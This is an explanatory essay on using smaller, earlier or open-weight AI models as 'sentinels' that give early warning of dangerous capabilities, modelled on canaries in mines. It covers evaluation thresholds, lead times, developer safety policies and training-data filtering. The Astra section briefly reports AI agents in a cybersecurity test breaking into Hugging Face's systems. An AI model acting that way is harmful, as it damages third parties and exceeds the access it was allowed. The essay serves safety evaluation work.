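# Using smaller or earlier AI models as early warning of dangerous capabilities: what the criteria for sentinel animals imply

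## What sentinel animals are and what a sentinel model would be

Sentinel animals are animals that people watch because their sickness, death or odd behaviour can give early warning of a danger to humans. Coal miners carried canaries underground to detect carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no colour, taste or smell. Health authorities keep chickens to track West Nile virus. Around Minamata Bay in Japan, cats that ate mercury-laden fish developed a neurological disease years before the same disease became epidemic among people.

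Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) similarly need early warning. Their models, the trained programs behind chatbots and automated agents, tend to gain abilities with each generation, and some of those abilities are dangerous. For example, a model may be able to find and exploit flaws in software, or help someone make a biological weapon. A developer would rather learn of such an ability before finishing the model that has it, and might get that warning by first testing a smaller, cheaper or earlier model. Biologists have worked out criteria for choosing sentinel animals, and the same criteria can guide the choice of a model. Nobody appears to have applied them to AI systematically, so each step from animals to models is an inference, and some of these inferences fail.

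In both fields, the *sentinel* is what people monitor and the *target* is what the warning concerns. For the canary, the target is the miner. For a *sentinel model*, the target is a more capable model, often a *frontier model*, one at or near the highest general capability of its time. *A survey of the transmission of infectious diseases/infections between wild and domestic ungulates in Europe*, a veterinary review, defines a sentinel species as one that differs from the target species, has an epidemiological link to it (at least a spatial one), and has a response that investigators can demonstrate. It recommends sentinels when the target is hard to sample or the sentinel is more abundant. Both reasons apply to AI, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and small models are plentiful and cheap to run.

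### Sentinels, indicators and monitors

Pollution researchers have used several words for organisms of this kind inconsistently. O'Brien, Kaneene and Poppenga (1993), in *The use of mammals as sentinels for human exposure to toxic contaminants*, found that the terms "indicator", "monitor" and "sentinel" had often caused confusion, and proposed standard definitions. A later review, *Environmental Diagnosis through a Flow Cytometric Approach*, distinguishes bioindicators, which give information about the quality of an environment, from biomonitors, which give quantitative information. Mussels and oysters can serve as biomonitors. According to the US National Research Council's *Animals as Sentinels* (1991), they accumulate some chemicals to 10,000 or even 100,000 times the concentration in the surrounding water, so laboratories can analyse their tissue to track how much of a chemical is present.

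Observers read a sentinel's response as a warning about someone or something else. A sentinel can provide this warning without measuring anything. The National Research Council pointed out that canaries were effective in mines even though nobody tried to measure how much gas they had taken in. Miners needed to know when to leave, and they could know that without knowing the percentage of gas in the air. The percentage became easier to measure after the First World War. *Tests of Carbon Monoxide Detector In Mines* (Harrington and Dyer, 1921) describes a pocket device from the US Chemical Warfare Service that forced a sample of air through a tube of chemicals. The chemicals turned from grey or white to green, and the user compared the shade with a colour scale.

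O'Brien and colleagues also urged investigators to state exactly what they want a sentinel to assess, and for which aspect of human health, and to limit their conclusions to that problem. Following this advice, testers who monitor a model for skill at exploiting software would not use the results to draw conclusions about biological weapons.

### The four criteria

A National Research Council committee reviewed animal sentinels at the request of the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry. Its report and later work yield four criteria for choosing a sentinel.

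The animal must show a measurable response to the agent. Death counts as a response, because when a very sensitive species dies off at a site, investigators can notice the carcasses or the lack of live animals. An animal that tolerates the agent can also work as a sentinel if it lives long enough to accumulate a detectable amount in its tissues.

A sentinel animal should be more susceptible than people, or more exposed. The National Research Council wrote that an animal may give early warning by responding sooner than people would under similar exposure, or by responding at a lower dose. Heavier exposure can also provide early warning. Household cats, for example, are exposed to more dust than their owners, and they swallow the dust on their fur when they lick it. *Dogs (Canis familiaris) as Sentinels for Human Infectious Disease*, a systematic review, also links earlier detection to greater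 exposure or susceptibility.

A sentinel animal's range must overlap with the place under study. A mouse that lives on a waste site is a better sentinel for that site than an animal that roams over many square kilometres and visits occasionally. Migratory animals are poor sentinels for pollution from a single source. Where no suitable species lives on the site, investigators can bring in a caged animal, as miners did with canaries.

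Finally, a sentinel animal must be easy to handle. Investigators have to count and catch the animals, and the population must be large enough to withstand the sampling. The review of dogs adds that the ideal sentinel poses no risk to the people in contact with it.

These criteria have rough equivalents for AI models. The measurable response is a result on a test. Susceptibility is how readily a given amount of training produces an ability, and exposure is everything that goes into the model: its training data, training tasks, tools and computing budget. Overlap of range means that the sentinel and target models received similar inputs. Ease of handling covers cost, access to the model and the safety of keeping it.

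According to the National Research Council, animals can be useful sentinels for three reasons. They share an environment with people, often including the same food, water and air. They respond to many toxic agents in ways similar to people, often through the same disease mechanisms. And they often fall ill sooner, because they live shorter lives or are more susceptible. For example, acute lead poisoning in a pet dog points to a risk of chronic poisoning for the children in the house. A dog with mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, suggests dangerous levels of asbestos in the home years before the owners would be expected to show any effect.

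The four criteria do not include similarity between the animal's response and the human one, although all of them presuppose it, and the two responses can differ. *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) Neurotoxicity in Sentinel and Non-Traditional Laboratory Model Systems* (Foguth, Sepúlveda and Cannon, 2020) reviews how a family of persistent industrial chemicals affects the nervous system. One of these chemicals, PFOS, lowered dopamine in a nematode worm and mostly raised it in a flatworm, possibly because the two species accumulate different amounts. An investigator with only one of the worms could not have known that the direction of the effect depended on the species. The National Research Council's committee acknowledged that researchers had usually not evaluated well enough how far animal data predict human health, and that extrapolation to people is inherently uncertain.

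### Why the canary worked

Carbon monoxide reduces the blood's capacity to carry oxygen. *The Response of Japanese Waltzing Mice and Canaries to Carbon Monoxide* (Yant, Patty and colleagues, 1930), a US Bureau of Mines report, explained why canaries and mice were used to detect the gas. A small animal breathes far more air relative to its blood volume than a person does, so in the same air it absorbs the gas faster and is seriously poisoned sooner.

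The Bureau had measured the difference some years earlier, and The Colliery Guardian (1913), a British mining journal, printed the following results for air that contained 0.25% carbon monoxide.

| | First distress | Collapse | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Mouse | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Pigeon | slight signs at 11 minutes | none reported | none reported |
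| Man, who left after 20 minutes | very sick an hour later | none | 8 hours |

The man left with little discomfort, but he had already absorbed enough gas to make him very sick an hour later. His own sensations gave him no usable warning, but the bird's collapse would have. The last safe moment to leave came before the twentieth minute, so a man watching the canary would have had less than 18 minutes to leave safely after it first showed distress. With a pigeon, he would have had less than nine. These are single sets of times without ranges, and one man's reaction is weak evidence about men in general, but the order in which the species reacted is clear.

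The gap between species also depended on the dose. In the stronger mixture, the mouse took three times as long as the canary to show distress. At 0.16%, a canary showed distress in 3 minutes and fell from its perch in 18, while a mouse took an hour, about twenty times as long, to show even slight weakness. Harrington and Dyer reported that mice show very little distress until the gas reaches about 0.20%, while canaries quickly show it at 0.15%. They added that men at hard work are quickly and seriously affected above 0.10%. If those figures are right, the canary's advantage was more that it reacted sooner than that it reacted to lower doses, and a man at hard work could be harmed by low concentrations of gas before a canary showed any effect.

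Explorers needed a fast warning because the air in a mine could change over a short distance. Thirty minutes after a test explosion in the Bureau's experimental mine at Bruceton, Pennsylvania, a sample from the main entry contained 0.16% carbon monoxide, while one taken 100 feet away, where ventilation had not resumed, contained 1.89%. An explorer who ignored the bird could walk within moments from air that would affect him slowly into air that would soon make him collapse. A bird carried in a cage met the criterion of overlapping range almost perfectly, since it breathed the same air as the explorer at the same time.

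Canaries were also easy to handle. The Colliery Guardian reported that the Bureau had tried English sparrows without much success because the birds it obtained did not survive captivity. Canaries could collapse and revive several times, and they showed distress about as quickly on later exposures as on the first, so a rescue party could use the same bird repeatedly.

By 1930 the Bureau had more experience with the animals and more reservations about them. Yant and colleagues warned that the margin of time is "not very wide", since the man absorbs gas while the bird is approaching visible poisoning. An occasional canary tolerates more gas than average and may show no symptoms until the man's poisoning is very uncomfortable and possibly serious. Users also had to keep the animals moving, because activity speeds up breathing and circulation, so an active animal takes up gas faster and responds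 earlier. Fright and the effort of staying on the perch usually kept canaries active, but in cold air they tended to sit still. Ordinary mice huddled in a corner, which lowered their sensitivity and hid the signs of poisoning. That presumably explains the Bureau's interest in Japanese waltzing mice, a breed that circles almost constantly.

### Capability evaluations and thresholds

A *capability evaluation* corresponds to watching the bird. It tests what a model can do when testers make a serious effort to prompt it, give it tools and let it try. To test skill at attacking software, they might give the model a practice system with a known flaw, some programming tools and a fixed number of attempts, and count how often it succeeds. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. It resembles the Bureau's effort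 to keep its animals moving. A model can look harmless because its testers made little effort, much as a cold canary could look healthy in bad air.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, argues for testing models for dangerous capabilities. It lists nine kinds, including cyber-offence, the acquisition of weapons, deception and the building of new AI systems. It treats a model's propensity to do harm as a separate matter that needs its own tests, so a warning about capability does not show how the model will tend to behave. The warning is still useful because the paper's rule of thumb assumes the worst about behaviour. Under this rule, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm,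 supposing that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself.

Shevlane and colleagues argued that "sufficiently concerning" results should lead a developer to delay a planned training run or pause one in progress. Deciding what is sufficient requires a *threshold*, the level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model's parameters or limits on who may use it. Several leading developers publish thresholds in their safety policies, usually as descriptions of what a model could help someone do. Testers must then decide what result on which test would correspond to each description.

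Once a threshold is set, a sentinel's value can be measured by its *lead time*, the interval between its warning and the moment the target crosses the threshold. In the Bureau's test the lead time was a matter of minutes, which was long enough to be useful to a man on foot. A developer who has to strengthen security or redesign a training run presumably needs much longer.

### Which models could serve

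The canary has appeared in writing on AI before, in a different role. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, in *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), proposed asking experts for milestones in AI research and mapping how they depend on one another. Their canaries are the milestones on which several others depend, and reaching one would warn of transformative progress. A milestone is an event in a whole field of research. A sentinel model is a particular system that somebody can run and test, and there are at least six kinds of candidate:

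- An early checkpoint of the target's own training run. Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. No other candidate is so closely related to the target, but the lead time can be no longer than what remains before the target crosses the threshold in the same run.
- A smaller sibling. Developers often train a family of models in several sizes, with similar data and methods, and the small ones cost much less to train and test.
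- The previous generation. This model is already complete, and its developer may have months of test results and reports from users.
- A small model distilled from a larger one. In distillation, developers train a small model to reproduce the outputs of a bigger one. The bigger model has to exist first, so a distilled model can warn about its teacher's successor but comes too late to warn about the training of the teacher itself.
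- An unrelated open-weight model. Anyone can download and modify such a model, which puts it within reach of academics and regulators who have no access to a developer's unreleased work.
- A model specially trained in the hazardous field. Testers take a finished model and give it further training on a narrower set of examples, a step known as *fine-tuning*, to bring out the ability in question. Of the six, this is the nearest to an animal that investigators choose for its heavy exposure.

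Shevlane and colleagues recommended about half of this list. They wrote that before a frontier training run, developers can try to forecast its results by studying weaker models from previous runs and experimental models built in preparation. During the run, researchers can repeat the evaluations at regular intervals. If the results are worrying, the developer can investigate the cause, change the training methods or train a smaller model than planned. The case for distilled, open-weight and specially trained models is based instead on the sentinel criteria, mainly ease of handling and exposure.

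### The sentinel that becomes the hazard

All these candidates differ from the canary in the same way. The gas that harms the canary is in the mine whether or not anyone brings a bird, and the bird's collapse adds nothing to the danger. But a model that succeeds on a test of software exploitation has acquired an ability that is itself the hazard. It therefore fails the condition that an ideal sentinel should pose no risk to those around it, and it fails by a wider margin when its response is clearer.

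The target also has a different role in AI, where it is the potential source of harm rather than the potential victim, as the miners were. The people at risk are a third party who may never hear of the test. The developer can control the hazard in a way miners could not control the gas, because it chooses the training that would produce the ability. If a warning leads the developer to change that training, the target may never cross the threshold, and nobody could then tell whether the sentinel had been right. This makes a sentinel model's predictive value even harder to establish than an animal's.

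The canary's small body also made it react quickly to gas, but being small gives a model no such advantage, because a weaker model normally gains an ability later than a stronger one, if at all.

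## Deciding what to be warned of, and how early

A weaker model can still give early warning if its developer tests it before the stronger model exists, or tests it for an easier ability that tends to appear before the dangerous one. Whether either approach works depends on what the warning is for, so before choosing a sentinel, a tester has to name the target model, the capability, the threshold and the action that a warning will trigger.

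How early a warning must come depends on the action it should trigger. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High level if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the Critical level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. At the High level, OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. At the Critical level, it needs safeguards during development, and its policy is to halt development until it has specified those safeguards. If a small model's results arrive when the target model is half trained, the warning may therefore be early enough for the High threshold but too late for the Critical one.

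The capability must be defined just as precisely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to produce a weapon of a known kind. The higher one requires the ability to replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind. A tester could look for the lower level by measuring whether novices do better at harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help. That test would reveal little about the higher level, because the novices' tasks do not include original design.

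Some thresholds can only be recognised in hindsight. OpenAI defines the Critical level of AI self-improvement partly by what it calls a lagging indicator: a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anyone relying on that indicator would learn that the threshold had been crossed months after it happened. OpenAI therefore adds a leading indicator, an AI agent that is better at research than human scientists.

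### Lead time

The lead time runs from when a tester has the sentinel's result until the target crosses the threshold. It has to be longer than the response takes. Time spent testing the sentinel shortens the lead time, so a test that takes a month gives a month less warning.

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra gives an idea of how long a response takes. On 7 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, along with the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards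 for success (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). That run restarted on 28 August, and on 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI released the model on 3 September with a *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI had tested the target itself. If the version it tested in early August was already over the threshold, the lead time was zero at best, and OpenAI made up for that by stopping work.

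Suppose OpenAI had wanted to avoid the pause by having its new controls ready on 7 August, and that its response time was 21 days, the time from that date to the restart of the large run. OpenAI would then have needed a sentinel's result by 17 July, and if the tests took a week, it would have had to start them by 10 July. A result on 27 July would have given a lead time of 11 days, ten days too short. The developer also has to forecast the crossing date. If OpenAI had thought Astra might cross two weeks earlier than expected, it would have needed the result by 3 July.

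Three weeks is probably too low an estimate of the response time. OpenAI had already begun to strengthen its research systems after an earlier incident, in which AI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller training runs on 1 September. A developer that started with weaker security would presumably need longer.

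### What developers' policies provide for

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, commits the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. These deadlines apply to publication and do not set how often Anthropic tests a model in training. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

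Earlier versions of the policy set more mechanical rules, which no longer apply. The original 2023 version included a sixfold safety buffer between current models and the threshold. From October 2024, the policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training. Effective compute counts gains in efficiency as extra computing power, so using three times the computing power three times as efficiently is a ninefold increase. The time limit had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this made teams test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. It dropped the sixfold buffer at the same time because it thought evaluation science was too immature for anyone to know how large a buffer should be.

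Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is the closest of the three policies to a system of sentinels. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first release and checks later versions for material gains in capability after a round of further training. The assessments use "early warning evaluations" to measure how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level, Google's term for its main thresholds. Google sets a lower "alert threshold" for each level, to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google analyses the risk and draws up a response.

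Google calls the distance between the two levels a safety buffer. Suppose scores on a test rise by *g* points a month, assessments take place every *t* months, and the response takes *r* months. A model that scores just below the alert threshold at one assessment may gain *g* × *t* points before the next, and another *g* × *r* points before the safeguards are ready. The buffer must therefore be at least *g* × (*t* + *r*) points. If scores rise by two points a month, assessments are three months apart and the response takes one month, the buffer has to be eight points. If progress then doubles to four points a month, eight points cover only two months, so the developer has to assess its models every month or lower the alert threshold. Google may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if the rate of progress makes the buffer inadequate.

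In April 2026 Google also added Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds at which it expects significant but less severe risks. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, machine-learning research, and misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend), but not cybersecurity. Each tracked level has its own safeguards, so when a model reaches one, the developer has measures to apply immediately as well as a warning of what may follow.

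OpenAI ties its tests mainly to releases. It runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that the model may have reached the High or Critical level. An internal advisory group can then ask for slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or trials by outside experts. If forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI selects a checkpoint to test during development. It also starts work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. The framework dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

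These companies mostly test the model they are worried about, or an earlier version of it, and get early warning by setting the threshold below the level of capability they consider dangerous. None of them relies chiefly on a separate sentinel model.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for developers whose models are well behind the best. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests that these developers start with cheap, published tests and set "pre-hazard thresholds" well below the scores of human experts and leading models. One such test asks multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols. Human experts scored 79% on it, and GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models that METR lists for reference, scored 57.4% and 73.1%. METR leaves the threshold blank for the developer to fill in.

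Under this template, the developer also forecasts how much computing power it would take to train a model that exceeds the thresholds, and discusses the forecast with an outside auditor every three to six months. Once a model crosses any threshold, the developer begins more intensive tests. It repeats these after a fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months, much as Anthropic once did. Before training a larger model, it must argue, with evidence, that the model will not cross a hazardous threshold without the necessary safeguards. If it cannot confirm that its security is adequate within four weeks of starting the more intensive tests, it halts frontier development. A sentinel that gave less than four weeks' notice could therefore leave such a developer with frontier development halted.

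### How late a test can be

Even a well-timed test may miss an ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how long a testing programme takes to detect that an AI system has crossed a threshold. They put danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and assume that testers can rank their tests along it. A system always fails tests for dangers beyond its actual level. Tests for dangers within its reach detect them at some rate, which may differ along the scale. If that rate is a constant *k*, then once the system is *d* points past the threshold, the chance that testers have detected the crossing is

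1 − exp(−*k* × *d*).

In their example, the threshold is at 5, the system's danger rises by one point per time step, and one testing programme has four times the detection rate of the other. The better programme takes half a step on average to detect the crossing. The worse one takes 1.5 steps and misses the crossing altogether in just under 10% of cases. If both programmes have few tests for dangers above level 6, the better one misses about 10% of crossings and the worse one 40%. If the threshold lies beyond the point where tests become scarce, both miss more than 80%.

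Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration. Their model also leaves out false alarms, and real dangers may not fit on one scale. The model still shows why an early-warning level has to lie below the threshold. At the moment of crossing, *d* is zero and so is the chance of having detected the crossing, which means a test for the threshold itself can only confirm that the system has already crossed it.

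The same formula shows how much a lower alert level helps. If the alert level is two points below the threshold and the detection rates are 2 and 0.5 (which reproduce the delays in the example), the better programme has a 98% chance of raising the alert before the system crosses the threshold, and the worse one has a 63% chance. If responding takes as long as the system needs to gain one point, the alert has to come within the first point, and the chances fall to 86% and 39%. A sentinel model weaker than its target would be somewhere in this range below the threshold, so testers need plenty of tests there. Bova and colleagues similarly recommend dividing effort between tests for severe dangers and tests close to the current frontier.

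### Why not test the target itself?

British mines replaced their canaries with electronic detectors in the 1980s. A detector measures the gas directly, so it works whether or not birds and people respond alike. By the same reasoning, a developer should test the target model itself instead of using sentinels.

The objection is correct when the target already exists, the tests are quick and affordable, and the developer can delay the dangerous step until the results are in. Developers can usually delay a release this way. OpenAI tested Astra directly, found the problem before release, and released the model with safeguards in place. No smaller model could have provided better evidence of what Astra could do. OpenAI's cheap automated tests also remove part of the case for cheap models, because they can show when the target needs a slower examination.

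Nobody can test a model before training it. If the threshold calls for safeguards during development, a positive result from the finished target model comes too late. Only an earlier or smaller model can inform the decision to begin a training run, and only a checkpoint can inform the decision to continue one. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold and first trained and evaluated models on a smaller scale. OpenAI said it aimed to assess the models' behaviour, validate safeguards and gather evidence of alignment, so the smaller models were sentinels for conduct more than for capability.

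Testing the target can also be dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. A warning from a weaker model would let a developer isolate its testing systems before running the target in them.

Slow tests are another reason to use a sentinel. If a laboratory study takes six months and the developer releases a new model every three, the study will always describe an older model, which the developer must in effect use as a sentinel for the current one. Under METR's template, a developer can sometimes take a related shortcut, arguing that its model lacks a capability by comparing the model's general abilities with those of another model that testers have already examined.

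### Which model should warn about which

The possible pairs differ most in the lead time they allow.

| Sentinel | Target | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Finished model from the same training run | No more than the rest of the run |
| Smaller sibling | Larger model in the same family | Depends on how long before the larger model the developer trains and tests it |
| Previous generation | Next model from the same developer | At most roughly the time between generations, less the time for testing |
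| Open-weight model | Current frontier model | Usually negative |
| Frontier model | Cheaper and open-weight models that follow | A few months, depending on the capability |

These limits apply if testers look for the same level of ability in both models. Testing for an easier ability can give earlier warning, but testers then have to show that the harder ability will follow. The time between generations may also be short, since only about a month separated two Claude results in 2026.

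Open-weight models are the easiest for outsiders to study, but they lag behind closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI.

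The lag in cybersecurity is longer than the overall figure of three months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reports that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills scored where closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. A tester who used the overall figure for cybersecurity would underestimate the lag by about half. All these figures compare general scores, and a model can match another's score without having the particular ability that a threshold describes.

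An open-weight model is therefore a poor sentinel for the frontier models of its own time. When it first shows an ability, the best closed models have probably had it for months, and anyone with access to one could have found out sooner. The open-weight model may still help warn about later generations.

A frontier model can also give early warning of the cheaper models that will follow it, including open-weight models whose users can remove the safeguards. OpenAI released Astra at the Critical level on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models continue to lag by six to seven months, one with similar cyber skills would appear in March or early April 2027. Software companies would then have half a year to find and repair flaws, and governments would have the same time to decide what to do about models that no developer can recall. The estimate is rough because the lag can change. Mozilla found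 that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If that continued, open models would catch up and the warning time would shrink.

OpenAI's framework already contains a version of this reverse inference. If a model has not crossed the High threshold, smaller models distilled from it, fine-tuned versions and compressed copies ordinarily need no additional safeguards, unless there is reason to believe their capability has increased significantly. Fine-tuning is the most likely source of such an increase, since it can add abilities the original model lacked.

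In the reverse direction, a model that warns about all later models must gain the ability before any of them, so it usually has to be the most capable model of its time. That model is generally also the most expensive to train, and it needs the tightest security. The canary's small size made it both susceptible and easy to handle, but the models that gain abilities first tend to be the hardest to handle. A regulator who wants six months' notice of what open-weight models will be able to do to software needs access to a frontier model, on its developer's terms. A research group that can only afford to test the open-weight model will get its result after attackers can already download that model.

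## Checking that both models receive the same inputs

After choosing a sentinel and a target, a tester still has to check that the two models receive similar inputs. A caged canary automatically breathed the same air as the miners, but developers choose each model's inputs separately, often change them from one model to the next, and may keep them secret. Of the four criteria, overlapping range therefore transfers worst from animals to AI.

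Mismatched inputs can cause missed warnings or false alarms. A warning is missed if the sentinel fails a test because it never received an input that gives the target the ability. The sentinel raises a false alarm if it passes because of an input the target will never receive.

### Seven inputs that can differ

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The choice of text can determine whether an ability appears at all. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) wanted to study medical knowledge, but found that even models with 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size) did poorly on the relevant tests after training on a general selection of web pages. Training on an educational selection from the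 same source gave reasonable scores. A model trained on the general pages, used as a sentinel, would therefore have failed to warn of the medical knowledge in a model of the same size trained on the educational ones.

Developers may also filter hazardous material out of the training text. Filtering only the sentinel's text may cause it to miss a danger in the target, while filtering only the target's may lead to a false alarm. Even if both models' text is filtered, the models may not match, because filters differ in what they let through and a model can learn from what remains. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from English documents that contained occasional French phrases.

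Some training text is synthetic, meaning another model wrote it. A sentinel trained on a stronger model's explanations may pass a test that a larger model trained on human writing would fail. If only the target was trained on such explanations, it may have capabilities that the sentinel's results did not lead testers to expect. Synthetic text can also raise a score without teaching the subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite biology papers with deliberate errors to try to suppress other models' knowledge of hazardous biology. Training on the rewritten papers often raised scores instead. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit superficial clues in the questions. A sentinel trained on such text could therefore score high enough to cause a false alarm.

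Reinforcement-learning tasks are another input. If a developer plans to train the target on thousands of programming tasks but the sentinel has had only pretraining, testing the sentinel probably won't reveal whatever those tasks add. Conversely, a small model trained on tasks very like the test may pass it without having the broader skill the test is supposed to detect.

Developers can match the training of two models of different sizes by total tokens, the small units into which they divide training data, or by tokens per parameter. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models that learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. They gave every model about 315 billion tokens, which came to about 39,000 per parameter for the smallest model and 105 for the largest. In *DETER*,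 Glarou and Jaggi (2026) gave their language models about 20 tokens per parameter at every size, so the larger ones received more in total. Toxicologists similarly choose between giving two animals the same dose and the same dose per kilogram. A small model trained in proportion to its size may fail to warn of capabilities that depend on subjects its training text seldom mentions. A small model with unusually long training could raise a false alarm about a larger one that had little training, although few developers would undertrain a frontier model.

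Tools can make up for missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology that a non-expert could answer easily with the right scientific abstract to hand. Models that had not been trained on the subject did well when given the abstract. A sentinel without a search tool may therefore miss a dangerous capability in a target that has one. The researchers add that such a target may not be much more dangerous than its search tool, which a person could use directly. Unequal inputs can also cause false alarms, because a small model that receives only the flawed part of a program has an easier task than a target that must search the whole program.

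The last input is the computing budget at test time, which limits how long a model can reason and how many attempts it gets. A sentinel given one short attempt may fail at a task where the target's users, with more money to spend, would succeed, while a sentinel given a large budget may pass a test that the target would fail under its users' actual limits.

A tester controls the tools and the test-time budget, and can match them for almost any pair of models. The other five inputs depend on the developer. The following table shows the usual situation for each kind of sentinel, inferred from how developers make such models.

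| Sentinel | Pretraining text and filtering | Synthetic or distilled data | Reinforcement-learning tasks | Quantity of training | Tools and test-time budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Same sources, except any added later | Same up to that point | Often none yet | Less | Can match, but the model may not yet use tools well |
| Smaller sibling | Usually similar | May include the larger model's outputs | Similar or fewer | Usually less in total, often more per parameter | Can match |
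| Previous generation | Older, perhaps with another filter | Older | Older and probably fewer | Usually less | Can match |
| Distilled model | Partly replaced by the teacher's outputs | Much more | Mostly indirect, through the teacher | Usually less | Can match |
| Unrelated open-weight model | Different and often secret | Often secret | Often secret | Sometimes published | Can match |
| Specially trained model | Those of the original model, plus hazardous text | Tester's choice | Tester's choice | More in the hazardous field | Can match |

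The checkpoint's inputs overlap most with the final model's, but it can still miss an important one. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 500 billion tokens of general text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructive and specialised material. A checkpoint from the end of the first phase would have received 91% of the training tokens but none of the final mixture.

### What filtering does to models of the same size

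O'Brien and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that training data can determine whether a model has a capability. They trained several language models from scratch, each with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the unfiltered collection. For another, they filtered out every document containing two or more terms from a list taken from papers on dual-use biology, research that could serve harmful as well as useful ends. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the first training phase and 9.36% in the second.

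The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions cover background knowledge, so a good score does not show that a model could help make a weapon. The unfiltered model scored about 50%. Blind guessing would give 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46%, so the researchers also used a stricter version in which the model never saw the possible answers side by side. The filtered models scored near chance on this version. They performed about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense, and they resisted as many as 300 million tokens of further training on hazard-related text. The models had the same size and general ability, yet any filtered one used as a sentinel for the unfiltered one would have failed to give warning.

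Filtering training data has a larger effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with and without medical text. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. When they filtered out medical words and phrases, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with 1/30 of the computing power. With both methods, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew.

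Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern after removing viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation, a score that is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, filtered and unfiltered models both gained about 0.23. The loss from filtering was statistically significant only at the two largest sizes, so a developer who had tried the filter only on the smallest model, as a sentinel for the larger ones, would have had little reason to think that it affected this ability.

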